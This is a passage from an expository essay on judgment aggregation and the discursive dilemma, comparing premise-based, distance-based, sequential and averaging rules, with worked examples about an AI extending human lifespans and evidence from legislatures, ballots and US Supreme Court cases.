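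Hartmann and Sprenger prove that, when each member is more likely than not to judge each premise correctly, the premise-based procedure is better than any other unbiased rule at getting all the premises right. Suppose first that every combination of true and false premises is equally likely before the vote, so the votes are the only evidence. Since each vote is more likely to be right than wrong, the most probable combination is the one that agrees with the majority on every premise, which is the one the premise-based procedure picks. An unbiased rule is equally reliable whichever combination is true, so the result also holds when some combinations were more likely from the start. However, the advantage can be small, as their numerical results suggest that adopting the full set of judgments that most members share is often only slightly less reliable.

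Right reasons matter most when someone can challenge a decision. Hartmann and Sprenger give the example of an unsuitable job applicant who can contest a rejection because the employer gave a false reason for it. They also accept that reasons sometimes matter little. A city council that rejects a new harbour because it wrongly expects the harbour to lose money has still made the right decision if the harbour would have ruined a marine reserve. Such a mistake would matter more for an AI that acts for many years, since it would apply the same mistaken premise to later questions.

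### When the conclusion is easier to judge

These results favour the premise-based procedure because they assume that people judge the premises well. List describes cases where people are better at judging the conclusion. The board of a space agency has to decide whether a shuttle is safe, which it is if and only if every component works. Suppose that one of five components is faulty, and that each expert has a 60 per cent chance of noticing that something is wrong. An expert who notices blames a single component. Overall, each expert has a 20 per cent chance of blaming the faulty component and a 10 per cent chance of blaming each of the other four. In a large group, about 60 per cent will say that the shuttle is unsafe, but at least 80 per cent will approve each component. The board would therefore wrongly declare the shuttle safe if it used the premise-based procedure, but not if it used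 the conclusion-based one.

List advises voting on whatever people judge reliably. For moral questions, the choice of procedure then depends on whether people are better at judging principles or particular cases. Kornhauser and Sager describe firm convictions about unjust laws, which would count in favour of the conclusion-based procedure if they are accurate as well as firm.

The result of the premise-based procedure also depends on how finely the premises are divided. Bovens and Rabinowicz give an example of a group judging "(A or B) and (C or D)". Majorities reject each of A, B, C and D, but accept "A or B" and "C or D". The group therefore rejects the whole statement if it votes on the four letters, but accepts it if it votes on the two "or" statements. Bovens and Rabinowicz leave open how serious this problem is. If accuracy is the aim, List's advice suggests voting at the level where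 people are most reliable.

The size of the gap between the procedures also depends on assuming that each person's judgments on p and q are independent. List considers the opposite extreme, in which people are right about p exactly when they are right about q. When both premises are true, each person then accepts c with probability r instead of r², and the two procedures always agree. Moral judgments probably fall in between, since a careful thinker is likely to do better on both questions.

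### Does the inconsistency disappear in large groups?

In *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, Dietrich and List extend the jury theorem to questions with many possible answers. They begin with Francis Galton's 1907 report on a fair where about 800 people guessed the weight of an ox. The median guess was 1,207 pounds and the true weight was 1,198. When an odd number of people answer a yes-or-no question, the median is the majority's answer.

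Dietrich and List call a person competent on a question if, whatever the facts are, the person is more likely than not to avoid guessing too high, and also more likely than not to avoid guessing too low. If people are competent on every question, equally reliable and independent of one another, the chance that the median answer to each question is right rises towards certainty as the group grows. Since the true answers are consistent with one another, the chance of an inconsistent collective view falls towards zero.

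This is a way out of the discursive dilemma only if people are competent on the conclusion as well as the premises. The voters with r = 0.6 are not, because when p and q are both true, each has only a 36 per cent chance of being right about c. A large group of them would then almost certainly accept p and q but reject c. This contradiction becomes more likely as the group grows, which is the opposite of what the theorem implies for competent voters.

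Dietrich and List themselves call these assumptions very unrealistic. They can allow people to differ in reliability, as long as people are competent on average. A more serious problem is that people talk to one another and rely on the same evidence, which sometimes misleads them all. In a second model, people's judgments are independent only after accounting for these shared influences. People also only *tend* to be competent, meaning that a reliability some distance above one half is at least as likely as one the same distance below it.

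Suppose the evidence on some question is good four times out of five, giving each person a 60 per cent chance of being right, and misleading one time in five, giving each a 40 per cent chance. One person is then right 56 per cent of the time, and a majority of 101 people about 79 per cent of the time. Even a much larger group cannot do better than 80 per cent, because the majority of a large group is almost always wrong when the evidence is misleading.

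Dietrich and List prove that this holds generally. Larger groups are still more accurate on questions where people tend to be competent, but their accuracy no longer approaches certainty unless people are always competent. Consistency is no longer guaranteed either. If the evidence misleads most people about c but not about p or q, the majorities will contradict one another however many people vote. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2010) had already proved a similar result for yes-or-no questions, which they sum up as "large crowds are fallible but better than small groups". They think it restores the importance of deliberation and education, which would seem unnecessary if a large enough crowd could not be wrong.

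Dietrich and List suggest one remedy, which is to take the median only on the premises and derive the rest. The group's view of the premises is then fairly accurate if people tend to be competent on them. But in a complex system such as the economy or the climate, it may be unclear which variables are the premises.

### Is there anything to be right about?

All these calculations assume that there is a fact for people to judge, as there was about the weight of the ox. Whether this is true of values is disputed. Estlund, in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, notes that some people doubt whether political questions have correct answers, and that others might ask why ordinary voters should be good at finding them. Bovens and Rabinowicz accept that the right decision is sometimes just the one that a legitimate procedure reaches. But they reply that people who lose a vote often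 accept the majority's right to decide and still think it made a mistake about the group's common goals. If such complaints can be justified, it makes sense to ask how accurate a procedure is. But the complaints show only that people treat these questions as having right answers, and they could be wrong about that.

Even if there are moral facts, nobody knows what r is. Galton could compare the guesses with the true weight, but nobody has an independent way to check whether longer lives are fair to later generations. If people had a 40 per cent chance of being right about q, a majority of a very large population would almost certainly get it wrong, and the premise-based procedure would use that mistaken judgment to reach its conclusion. People's moral judgments also share many influences, such as upbringing, culture and human psychology. Yudkowsky's extrapolation would add another, since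 it models people developing together. Eight billion extrapolated judgments might therefore provide much less evidence than eight billion independent ones.

Someone might instead hold that the right answer on c is whatever humanity's extrapolated volitions support. The volitions would then determine the right answer instead of being evidence for it, so the jury theorem would give no reason to prefer either procedure, even though an AI could still make mistakes about what a particular person would want. The theorem could still apply to factual questions behind the premises, such as whether longer lives would leave fewer jobs for young people, but extrapolation should already correct people's factual mistakes before anyone combines their judgments.

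## Can the collective view be chosen as a whole instead of question by question?

The premise-based procedure drops independence for the conclusion, but someone first has to decide which propositions are the premises. A group can avoid that choice by comparing complete sets of judgments and adopting the one that best fits its members' views. If it considers only consistent sets, it can't contradict itself, and it can still count everyone equally. However, it's difficult to decide what "best fits" means.

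### Fewest disagreements

A *distance-based rule* selects the consistent set of judgments with the smallest total distance from the members' own sets. The distance between two sets is usually the number of questions on which they differ. In the longer-lives example, only four sets are consistent, because c must be accepted exactly when both p and q are. With three equal camps, the distances are as follows.

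| Candidate view on p, q, c | From yes, yes, yes | From yes, no, no | From no, yes, no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes, yes, yes | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| yes, no, no | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| no, yes, no | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| no, no, no | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

The views of the three camps tie, so the rule excludes only the view that nobody holds. In *Judgment Aggregation: A Primer*, Grossi and Pigozzi (2014) get the same totals for the three judges. Camps of unequal size can break the tie. If the "yes, yes, yes" camp makes up 40 per cent of the population and the other two make up 30 per cent each, the total for "yes, yes, yes" is 40 × 0 + 30 × 2 + 30 × 2, or 120.

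| Candidate view on p, q, c | Camps of 40, 30 and 30 | Camps of 30, 35 and 35 |
|---|---|---|
| yes, yes, yes | 120 | 140 |
| yes, no, no | 140 | 130 |
| no, yes, no | 140 | 130 |
| no, no, no | 180 | 160 |

Majorities in both populations accept p, q and not-c, so the group has to overrule one majority, which under this rule is the smallest in this case. In the first population, 70 per cent accept each premise and only 60 per cent reject c, so the group extends lives even though that 60 per cent object. In the second, 65 per cent accept each premise and 70 per cent reject c, so the group leaves lives as they are, but p and q tie for which premise to give up.

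The rule keeps a good deal of responsiveness. *A partial taxonomy of judgment aggregation rules and their properties* (Lang, Pigozzi and colleagues, 2015) shows that it adopts the majority judgments whenever these are consistent. It is also the counterpart of a method for rankings that John Kemeny proposed in 1959, which picks the ranking that reverses the fewest of the voters' preferences between pairs of options. In Condorcet's cycle, equal thirds of the voters rank the options x, y, z, then y, z, x, then z, x, y. Those three rankings tie under Kemeny's method, since each reverses 4 preferences for every three voters, while each of the other three possible rankings reverses 5.

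If Kemeny's method produces the same ranking for two separate groups, it also produces that ranking when the groups are combined, which makes it well suited to a very large population. The distance-based rule for judgments has the same property. Young and Levenglick proved in 1978 that Kemeny's method is the only one for rankings that has this property, treats all options alike, and follows the majority where the majority's preferences are consistent.

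The rule also does better than the premise-based procedure in Nehring's case where all three judges oppose damages. Awarding damages has a total distance of 6, while each judge's own view has a total of 4, so the court dismisses the claim. But the rule does not always respect unanimity. In a case adapted from one that Lang and colleagues use for related rules, three people all accept p and must also settle four practical matters, such as how to test treatments and who should pay. Each matter has two options, and the three people also judge the statement that if p is true, at least one of those options is right. On each matter, the first person accepts this statement and one option, the second accepts it and the other option, and the third rejects the statement and both options.

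On every matter, then, majorities accept the "if" statement and reject both options, which is inconsistent with p. To keep p, the group must overrule a two-to-one majority on each of the four matters, which adds four disagreements. If it rejects p instead, all four "if" statements are true in standard logic, and it can follow its majorities on everything else. That adds only three disagreements, one for each person, so the group rejects p even though everyone accepts it.

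The outcome also depends on how many propositions express the same point. In the population with camps of 40, 30 and 30 per cent, suppose the agenda contains c in three different wordings. "Yes" to everything now has a total disagreement of 240, because each opponent disagrees with it on one premise and on all three versions of c. Accepting one premise and rejecting the rest has a lower total, 220, so the group no longer extends lives. Adler has a more general worry. If a government compares a policy that makes people happier with one that gives them more freedom, it would be odd if the answer depended on whether a third policy, on health, was also under discussion.

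Grossi and Pigozzi report a related objection by Duddy and Piggins. Two people who both accept p but differ on q must also differ on c, so the usual distance counts one disagreement twice. Duddy and Piggins instead count the fewest changes needed to get from one view to the other, where every view along the way must be consistent and changing q and c together can count as one change. With equal camps, the totals become 2 for "yes, yes, yes", 3 for the views of the other two camps, and 4 for "no, no, no". The smallest total wins, so the group extends lives. On this agenda, the new distance is the number of premises on which people differ, so the rule always agrees with the premise-based procedure, even though nobody has labelled p and q as premises.

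Designers who chose how to measure distance could therefore decide whether an AI extended lives. Another version picks the collective view that is as close as possible to the person who disagrees with it most. That protects outliers but ignores how many people hold each view, so the three camps would tie even if they made up 98, 1 and 1 per cent of the population.

Giving up independence also lets people gain by misreporting their views. With camps of 40, 30 and 30 per cent, the second camp could stop the extension of lives by pretending to reject p as well as q and c. The total for "yes, yes, yes" would rise to 150, and that for "no, yes, no" would fall to 110.

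Choosing the whole set of answers at once can also be hard to compute. Ten independent yes-or-no questions allow about a thousand consistent sets of answers, and a hundred allow about 10³⁰. Endriss, Grandi and Porello (2014) prove in *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* that finding the consistent set with the fewest disagreements is at least as hard as any problem in the class NP, so no fast method works for every agenda unless P equals NP. Majority voting and the premise-based procedure, by contrast, are easy to compute. The obstacle is the number of connected questions rather than the size of humankind, because the usual rule needs only the number of votes for each proposition. An AI that approximated the answer might get close decisions wrong.

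### Settling questions in order

*Sequential rules* need much less searching. The group takes the questions in a fixed order and follows the majority on each, unless its earlier answers already determine the answer. The results are always consistent, but they depend on the order. In the life-extension example with equal camps, the group extends lives if c comes last and refuses if c comes earlier, because the first two answers always determine the third.

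Grossi and Pigozzi repeat an example from Dietrich and List in which three presidents consider whether a country has weapons of mass destruction, whether to take action against it, and whether to act if and only if it has the weapons.

| | Weapons? | Act if and only if weapons? | Act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| President 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| President 2 | no | no | yes |
| President 3 | no | yes | no |
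| Majority | no | yes | yes |

If the presidents take the questions from left to right, they conclude that they should not act. If they go from right to left, they first decide to act. They then have to infer from that decision that the country has the weapons, which would justify acting but which two of them deny.

A sequential rule responds fully to the votes on early questions but may ignore them on later ones. Whoever sets the order therefore has a lot of power, and voters can gain by misreporting their views on early questions. For an AI that acted over many years, events would partly set the order. Two AIs could serve the same people, with the same judgments, and end up with different values because one happened to face a question about fairness earlier than the other did.

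The votes can determine the order. Lang and colleagues describe a *ranked-agenda rule*, which starts with the judgment that has the most support and works down, skipping any judgment that contradicts those already accepted. With camps of 40, 30 and 30 per cent, it accepts p and q first, and these require it to accept c. It never overrules a unanimous judgment, because unanimous judgments come first and are consistent with one another. Adding new wordings of c would not change the result either, since they would all have the same support. Both properties seem to be advantages over counting disagreements. The drawbacks are that two populations that separately reach the same view may reach a different one when combined, and that people can still gain by misreporting their judgments.

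### Averaging degrees of belief

The group could give up yes-or-no answers and assign each proposition the average of its members' probabilities. If the three equal camps are certain of their views, the averages are 2/3 for p, 2/3 for q and 1/3 for c. These figures are consistent because all of them hold if there is a one-third chance that p and q are both true, a one-third chance that only p is, and a one-third chance that only q is.

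This holds beyond the example, because averaging consistent sets of probabilities always gives another consistent set. *Social Choice Theory*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a theorem from the early 1980s, due to Aczél and Wagner and to McConway. For agendas that contain all the logical combinations of their propositions and are not trivially small, weighted averages are the only rules that work for every profile, give consistent probabilities, satisfy independence, and assign zero to anything to which everyone assigns zero. Similar conditions led to a dictator when judgments had to be yes or no. Here the weights can be equal, so the group can be coherent, treat everyone alike and decide each question separately. Weighted averages are also easy to calculate.

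Averaging also has defects. In Nehring's example, the two business partners both think that two events are independent, but their average probabilities are 50 per cent for each event and only 9 per cent for both together. If the events were independent, the probability of both would be 25 per cent, so the collective view implies a connection that neither partner believes in.

Another problem with averaging is that the result can depend on whether people average their opinions before or after learning new evidence. Suppose one person thinks a piece of evidence has a 90 per cent chance of turning up and would be 90 per cent sure of a theory if it did. For a second person, both figures are 10 per cent. If the evidence turns up and they average their revised opinions, the theory gets 50 per cent. If they average first, the collective probability of the evidence is 50 per cent and that of the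 evidence and the theory together is 41 per cent, so the theory gets 82 per cent when the evidence turns up. An AI would therefore reach different conclusions depending on whether it revised humanity's combined opinion or combined people's revised opinions. Multiplying people's probabilities together in a suitable way (geometric averaging) removes this discrepancy but violates independence.

People can also exaggerate. Dietrich and List point out that a member who thinks the average is too low can raise it by reporting a higher figure than they believe.

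### The lottery paradox

The conflict returns when the group has to turn its probabilities into yes-or-no judgments. If the group of three camps accepts every proposition more probable than one half, it again accepts p and q and rejects c. The same difficulty arises in the *lottery paradox*, which Henry Kyburg described in 1961. In a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 99.9 per cent chance of losing. Someone who accepts every proposition that probable must accept that each ticket will lose, and therefore that no ticket will win.

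Douven and Romeijn, in *The Discursive Dilemma as a Lottery Paradox*, show that the two problems have the same structure. If 1,000 voters are each sure that a different ticket will win, then 999 of them accept that ticket 7 will lose, and the share of voters who accept any proposition equals its probability. A theorem about the lottery therefore becomes a theorem about voting, and it doesn't assume independence. It covers every rule that depends only on formal features, such as numbers of votes and logical relations, and not on what the propositions mean or the order in which they come up. The theorem assumes that the group's judgments are consistent and that a group that accepts two propositions also accepts their conjunction. When the voters form parties of equal size, each with a different set of views, and the agenda contains all the logical combinations of its propositions, a group using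 such a rule can accept only what every voter accepts.

The three camps show why. Suppose the rule accepts p, which the first two camps support. If the first and last camps change places, p has the support of the last two camps, as not-c did before the change. If the second and last camps change places instead, p has the support that q had. The propositions p, q and not-c can't be distinguished by form alone, so the rule must accept all three and contradict itself. On such an agenda, the distance-based rule can only produce a tie. Sequential rules avoid the problem because they use the order of the questions, and the premise-based procedure avoids it because somebody has picked out the premises.

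Equal parties can occur even in a population of billions, because each person counts as a party of one if no two people agree on everything, and 33 independent yes-or-no questions allow more than eight billion different sets of answers. A rule can still work on an agenda this long if it treats the 33 basic questions differently from their combinations, but then somebody has to decide which questions are basic. Douven and Romeijn conclude that voting rules must depend at least partly on the content of the propositions.

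An AI could avoid the paradox by acting on probabilities without converting them into judgments, but it would then need to know how much was at stake if c was right and if c was wrong.

### Beliefs and values that cancel out

People disagree about how good or bad outcomes would be, as well as how likely they are. Averaging their beliefs and, separately, their values can overrule a preference that everyone shares. Suppose longer lives would either slow social change or speed it up. Half the population likes slow change and expects longer lives to bring it, while the other half likes fast change and expects longer lives to bring that. Everyone assigns a value of zero to leaving lifespans as they are.

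| | Chance of slower change | Value if slower | Value if faster | Expected value of extending lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 90% | +1 | −5 | +0.4 |
| Other half | 10% | −5 | +1 | +0.4 |
| Average beliefs and values | 50% | −2 | −2 | −2 |

A group that combines its members' beliefs and values separately can refuse longer lives even when every member wants them. Combining the beliefs and values in another way would not remove the problem. Hylland and Zeckhauser in 1979, and Mongin in the 1990s, proved results of this kind. According to *Manipulation of Belief Aggregation Rules* (2024), Mongin showed that when people differ in both beliefs and tastes, only a dictatorship can respect every unanimous preference between uncertain prospects and also have a single set of probabilities and utilities, as a rational individual would. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences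 under uncertainty?* (2025) extends the difficulty to groups with more flexible attitudes to uncertainty.

Economists call this kind of shared preference *spurious unanimity*. Each half of the population wants longer lives only because it thinks the other half is wrong about the effects, and at least one half must be badly mistaken. Overruling both halves looks more defensible than overruling people who agree for the same reason. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) discusses a weaker requirement, that the group respect unanimity only between options whose relevant outcomes everyone values in the same way. The group can then add up people's tastes and use weighted averages of their beliefs. It would not have to respect the preference for longer lives in the table, because the two halves want opposite things.

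People may still misreport their views to influence the outcome. *Manipulation of Belief Aggregation Rules* cites a 2020 result by Bahel and Sprumont about rules that respect unanimity and never reward people for misstating their beliefs or tastes. Under any such rule, a single person decides what happens in each possible state of the world.

### Adding up strengths of preference

If everyone used the same probabilities, beliefs and values could no longer cancel out in this way. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) notes that the founding result for that case is a theorem the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. The theorem assumes that each person, and the group, ranks gambles by expected utility, and that the group is indifferent between two gambles whenever all its members are. The group's utility must then be a weighted sum of its members' utilities, w₁u₁ +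 w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ, plus a constant.

The reason is that each person's utility for a fifty-fifty gamble between two outcomes is the average of their utilities for those outcomes, and the same must hold for the group. Because of the condition on indifference, the group's utility can depend only on its members' utilities. It must be a weighted sum of them, because no other function always gives the average of two group utilities when each member's utilities are averaged.

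Adding up utilities gives a consistent and complete ranking. It keeps a form of independence, because the comparison between two options depends only on how much people value those two. Once the designers know the utilities, the sums are easy to compute, although finding the best of a huge number of options may be hard. The ranking depends on how many people hold a preference and how strongly they hold it, so a minority with strong preferences can outweigh a majority with weak ones.

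The theorem doesn't determine the weights, and equal weights are meaningless without a common scale for people's utilities. Suppose the three camps are the same size, and members of the first value extending lives at +10 while members of the other two value it at −4. The sum for one person from each camp is +2, so the AI should extend lives. If we halve the first camp's utilities, the sum is −3 and it should not. Halving a person's utilities changes none of their preferences, even between gambles, so no choice they make can show which scale is right. Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that without comparisons of utility between people, Arrow's impossibility returns even when the strength of each person's own preferences is known.

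Designers could give everyone the same range, from 0 for the worst option to 1 for the best. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this may be unfair, since someone content with cheap food would then count as no better off on that diet than someone satisfied only by caviar. People would also have a reason to exaggerate how much they care.

Sen and John Weymark also criticized Harsanyi's theorem, questioning whether numbers that represent choices between gambles measure how well people's lives go. Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that a sum leaves out whether people get a fair chance. Suppose one treatment could extend either of two people's lives by the same amount. The sum is the same whether one of them gets it for certain or they toss a coin, but the coin toss seems fairer.

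Adler accepts that we can compare people's well-being, at least roughly. Someone with good health, a decent job and a loving family is better off than someone who is poor, depressed and alone. But he doubts that moral preferences have strengths that can be compared this way. It would be strange to say that a ban on factory farming leaves a believer in animal rights "morally better off" than a sceptic. He also thinks we call things morally better or worse without giving them degrees of goodness. That seems too strong, since people readily say one wrong is much worse than another. His doubt about comparing different people's moral preferences is harder to answer. An AI might add up what longer lives would be worth to the people who lived them, but the strength of someone's feelings about later generations doesn't measure how unfair longer lives would be to those generations.

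## How often does the conflict arise, and does a larger group make it likelier?

Every way of avoiding the conflict has a drawback, such as silence on some questions, a disputed list of premises or an arbitrary scale for people's utilities. If majority votes rarely contradicted one another, a group could vote question by question and accept one of these drawbacks only when they did. List gives two possible reasons why we seldom notice the conflict. The pattern of views that causes it may be rare, or it may be common but hidden, because a group that votes only on the premises, or only on the conclusion, never records the contradiction.

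### From three people to a thousand

Anyone who accepts the link in the life-extension example accepts both p and q, only p, only q, or neither. In List's simplest model, each person is equally likely to hold any of these four views, independently of everyone else. Three people's views can therefore form 4 × 4 × 4, or 64, equally likely combinations. The majorities contradict one another only if one person accepts both p and q, another accepts only p and the third accepts only q. There are six ways to assign those views to three people, so the probability of a conflict is 6/64, or about 9 per cent.

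The figure rises to 22 per cent for 11 people and 25 per cent for 31, and then hardly changes. In a large group, each premise has an even chance of winning a majority, so both premises win majorities about a quarter of the time. Only about a quarter of the people accept both premises, so a majority almost always rejects c.

Real opinions are unlikely to be so evenly spread. The published version of List's analysis, *The probability of inconsistencies in complex collective decisions* (2005), also considers the assumption that every way of dividing the group among the four views is equally likely. In a very large group, both premises then have majority support in a quarter of the possible divisions. In half of those, most people accept both premises, so there is no conflict. The probability of a conflict is therefore one in eight.

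How often the conflict arises depends a lot on the distribution of views, which these averages don't show. The next table gives List's results for several distributions. Its first column shows the chances that a person accepts both premises, only p, only q, or neither.

| Both / only p / only q / neither (%) | 3 people | 101 people | 1,001 people | As the group grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 / 25 / 25 / 25 | 9% | 25% | 25% | tends to 25% |
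| 26 / 25 / 25 / 24 | 10% | 34% | 54% | tends to 100% |
| 24 / 27 / 25 / 24 | 10% | 24% | 19% | tends to 0 |
| 49 / 20 / 20 / 11 | 12% | 58% | 74% | tends to 100% |
| 51 / 20 / 20 / 9 | 12% | 42% | 26% | tends to 0 |
| 55 / 20 / 20 / 5 | 13% | 16% | 0.1% | tends to 0 |
| 33 / 33 / 33 / 1 | 22% | 99.9% | almost 100% | tends to 100% |

List proves that, as the group grows, the probability of a conflict tends to 100 per cent if a person is more likely than not to accept p, more likely than not to accept q, and less likely than not to accept both. If any of these inequalities is reversed, the probability tends to zero. As in the jury theorem, this is because the shares of a large group that accept p, q and both come very close to the underlying probabilities.

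A larger group therefore makes the conflict likelier in some populations and less likely in others. If 49 per cent of the population accept both premises, the conflict becomes almost certain as the group grows. If 51 per cent do, it eventually disappears, although in a group of three its probability is nearly the same in both cases. In the 51 per cent case, the probability rises to 44 per cent at 31 people before it falls.

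If all eight billion people on Earth formed their views independently, the share accepting a proposition would typically differ from its expected value by less than a thousandth of a percentage point. Unless a vote was extraordinarily close, whether the majorities conflict would therefore depend on how views are distributed, with almost no role for chance.

A small committee drawn from the same population would often avoid the conflict, but not for a good reason. Suppose we pick three people at random from the three equal camps on longer lives. Their majority views contradict one another only if each person comes from a different camp, which happens 22 per cent of the time. Otherwise at least two come from the same camp, and the committee adopts that camp's view. It is consistent because chance has left out at least one camp and given another a majority.

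List's model gives everyone the same probabilities, which is unrealistic for a population with different religions and upbringings. *The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox* (Liu and Xia, 2021) relaxes this assumption. In its model, an adversary chooses each person's probabilities from a permitted set to make the conflict as likely as possible. These probabilities can be related in any way, but once they are set, people's judgments vary independently. The analysis covers any number of premises, any rule by which the premises settle the conclusion, and any fixed thresholds for acceptance. It assumes that every combination of judgments on the premises has at least some small probability.

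As the group grows, the highest probability of conflict the adversary can achieve is zero, shrinks towards zero, or stays above some fixed positive level. If everyone has a 64 to 70 per cent chance of accepting both premises, with the rest divided equally among the other three views, the probability of conflict shrinks exponentially. But if the adversary can give each person either equal chances of all four views, or a 4 per cent chance of accepting neither premise and a 32 per cent chance of each other view, the probability never becomes negligible, even if the adversary tries to prevent conflict. List's main lesson therefore still holds when people's probabilities differ.

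### Popular premises and an unpopular conclusion

The more premises a conclusion depends on, the more popular each premise can be while a majority still rejects the conclusion. Suppose an AI should extend lives only if four conditions hold, and 80 per cent of people accept each one. If their views on the four are independent, 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 41 per cent, accept all of them, so a majority rejects the conclusion. With ten conditions that each have 90 per cent support, only 35 per cent accept them all.

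Independence between judgments on the conditions matters a great deal. If the same fifth of the population rejects all four conditions, 80 per cent accept the conclusion and there is no conflict. If a different fifth rejects each condition, only 20 per cent accept the conclusion. We need to know whether the people who doubt one condition also doubt the others, and we can't learn that from separate polls on each condition.

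Adding premises does not always make the conflict more likely either. If all combinations of views are equally likely, each premise has an even chance of winning a majority. In a large group, the chance that every premise wins a majority is then about one in eight with three premises and less than one in a thousand with ten. But this depends on the combinations being exactly equally likely. List gives a case with three premises in which 12.6 per cent of people accept all three, 12.4 per cent accept none, and 12.5 per cent hold each of the six other combinations of views. Each premise has 50.1 per cent support, so in a large enough group the conflict is almost certain.

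The same arithmetic can produce the opposite conflict when any one reason is enough to support a policy. Suppose there are four possible reasons and 80 per cent of people reject each, again independently. Then 59 per cent accept at least one reason and support the policy, although a large majority rejects each reason for it.

### When people can stand in a line

Some patterns of opinion rule out the conflict. List (2002), in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, describes one that he calls *unidimensional alignment*. It holds if we can place the members in a line so that, for every proposition, all its supporters stand to one side of all its opponents. The dividing point can differ between propositions.

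Here are five people arranged from the most to the least favourable towards longer lives.

| | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Dan | Eve | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p (good for those who live them) | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| q (fair to later generations) | yes | yes | no | no | no | no |
| c (an AI should extend lives) | yes | yes | no | no | no | no |

Chloe, who stands in the middle, gives the same answers as the majority. This must happen whenever an odd number of people line up in this way. The supporters of a proposition form an unbroken block from one end of the line, so the block includes the middle person if they are a majority and stops short of that person if they are a minority. The middle person therefore agrees with the majority on everything, and since that person's views are consistent, the majority's are too. With an even number of people, the group accepts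 whatever the two middle people both accept, and it lacks a view only where the vote is tied.

People can be aligned even if they disagree on the answers, as long as their views differ along a single dimension, such as from liberal to conservative, with the supporters of each proposition on one side of some point and its opponents on the other. The votes on minimum ages of 100, 120 and 150 had this structure automatically. World opinion on longer lives might come close to it if one attitude, such as trust in technology, shaped people's answers to both p and q.

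The premises p and q are about different things, so it is easy to accept either without the other. On this agenda, alignment fails as soon as one person accepts both premises, another accepts only p and a third accepts only q. The last two must stand on opposite sides of the first, so the supporters of c, who accept both premises, would have opponents on each side. Among eight billion people, all three views surely exist.

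Alignment is sufficient for consistency but not necessary. If most of the population lines up, the majority judgments stay consistent as long as the exceptions are too few to reverse any of them. List also extends the result to agendas that divide into separate topics, with a different line for each. This would help if people lined up one way on economic questions and another on religious ones, but not if a conclusion depended on both topics, because they would then no longer be separate.

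Even professional politicians in a two-party system can vote in a pattern that would produce the conflict. *The paradox of multiple elections* (Brams, Zwicker and Kilgour 1998) compares the winners of separate votes with the combinations that voters choose. One of its cases is a pair of votes in the US House of Representatives in 1993, on President Clinton's budget and on the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA). Both passed, but only 18 per cent of members voted for both. Another 32 per cent supported only the budget and 36 per cent only NAFTA. Most Democrats and no Republicans voted for the budget, while 75 per cent of Republicans and 40 per cent of Democrats voted for NAFTA. If members had also been asked whether both bills deserved to pass, and had answered as they voted, 82 per cent would have said no.

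### Ballots that nobody cast

In a much larger example, California voters faced 28 statewide propositions in November 1990, on subjects from child care to the environment. Brams and colleagues used records of about 1.8 million ballots from Los Angeles County. Counting only that county, 11 of the propositions passed and 17 failed, and no voter had voted for that combination of results.

This is less surprising than it sounds. Brams and colleagues point out that 28 yes-or-no questions allow about 268 million combinations, so fewer than two million voters must leave more than 99 per cent of them unused. Between 7 and 16 per cent of voters abstained on each proposition, and a single abstention kept a ballot from matching the result. The most common ballots were blank on all 28 propositions (1.75 per cent) or marked no on all of them (1.72 per cent).

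Three related proposals to borrow money for environmental purposes make a better test, because they allow only eight combinations. The first and third won and the second lost. Fewer than 6 per cent of voters had chosen this compromise, making it the fifth most common of the eight combinations. By contrast, 26 per cent voted for all three proposals and 25 per cent against all three.

Neither result is a discursive dilemma as it stands, because the measures were logically separate. Passing some and rejecting others involves no contradiction, and a voter who chose a different combination may still have been content with the outcome. According to List, the majority judgments would presumably have been inconsistent if the winning answers on the three proposals had been the conditions for some further conclusion, or if people had voted separately on that combination. The figures therefore show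 that a large electorate can hold the pattern of views needed for the conflict, in which different people make up the majorities on different proposals.

Separate votes can produce a combination of winners that is also the most popular one. In 1976 Americans elected a Democratic president, Senate and House, and the same combination won in 41 per cent of congressional districts in states with a Senate race, more than any other. In 1980 they elected a Republican president and Senate with a Democratic House, a combination that won in only 14 per cent of these districts and ranked fourth. Brams and colleagues had to treat each district as a single voter, which hides most of the variety within it.

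Condorcet's cycles seem to be rarer. Brams and colleagues repeat a reconstruction of one in the US House in 1846, over whether to ban slavery in land acquired from Mexico, but such cases rest on guesses about members' preferences in votes that never took place. List notes a striking lack of good evidence for cycles in large electorates. He also shows why the two problems might differ in frequency. If views start out evenly spread, moving a tiny share of people from "neither premise" to "both premises" makes the discursive dilemma almost certain in a large group. No equally simple change does the same for cycles, which require several inequalities to hold at once.

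### Split reasoning on the Supreme Court

Courts are the best place to look for the conflict because judges publish their reasons as well as their verdicts. *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* describes the most systematic search so far, by the political scientist Matthew Hitt. He searched US Supreme Court decisions from 1946 to 2010 for cases in which no opinion had majority support. He kept those that also involved several legal issues, or in which the winning side did not follow the court's usual left-right division. He read the resulting 155 candidates and counted 146 as dilemmas.

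That is a little over two a year, out of thousands of decisions, so the conflict is uncommon on this court. The count probably misses some cases. A later search looked for decisions in which a majority shared a reason for the verdict but split over the grounds for that reason. An AI model found candidates, and people checked them. Together with Hitt's list, the search produced 16 such cases, 11 of which were not on Hitt's list. However, it used a broader definition that also covered cases where some judges were silent on a reason.

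In a well-known case from 1949, five of the nine US Supreme Court justices upheld a law that let residents of the District of Columbia sue people from the states in federal court. They gave two different justifications, neither of which had majority support. Some later courts followed the votes on the reasons, and others followed the verdict.

*What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* also tests how judges treat such decisions afterwards. If later judges saw the Supreme Court as having a mind of its own, as List and Pettit's account of groups implies, they should give the official grounds for a decision, set out in the leading opinion, as much weight as the reason that a majority supported. The paper uses an AI model to classify later citations of 14 of the 16 cases as positive, negative or neutral. Judges cited the majority-backed reason slightly more favourably than the official grounds,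 and also more favourably than the rival grounds offered by other judges on the winning side.

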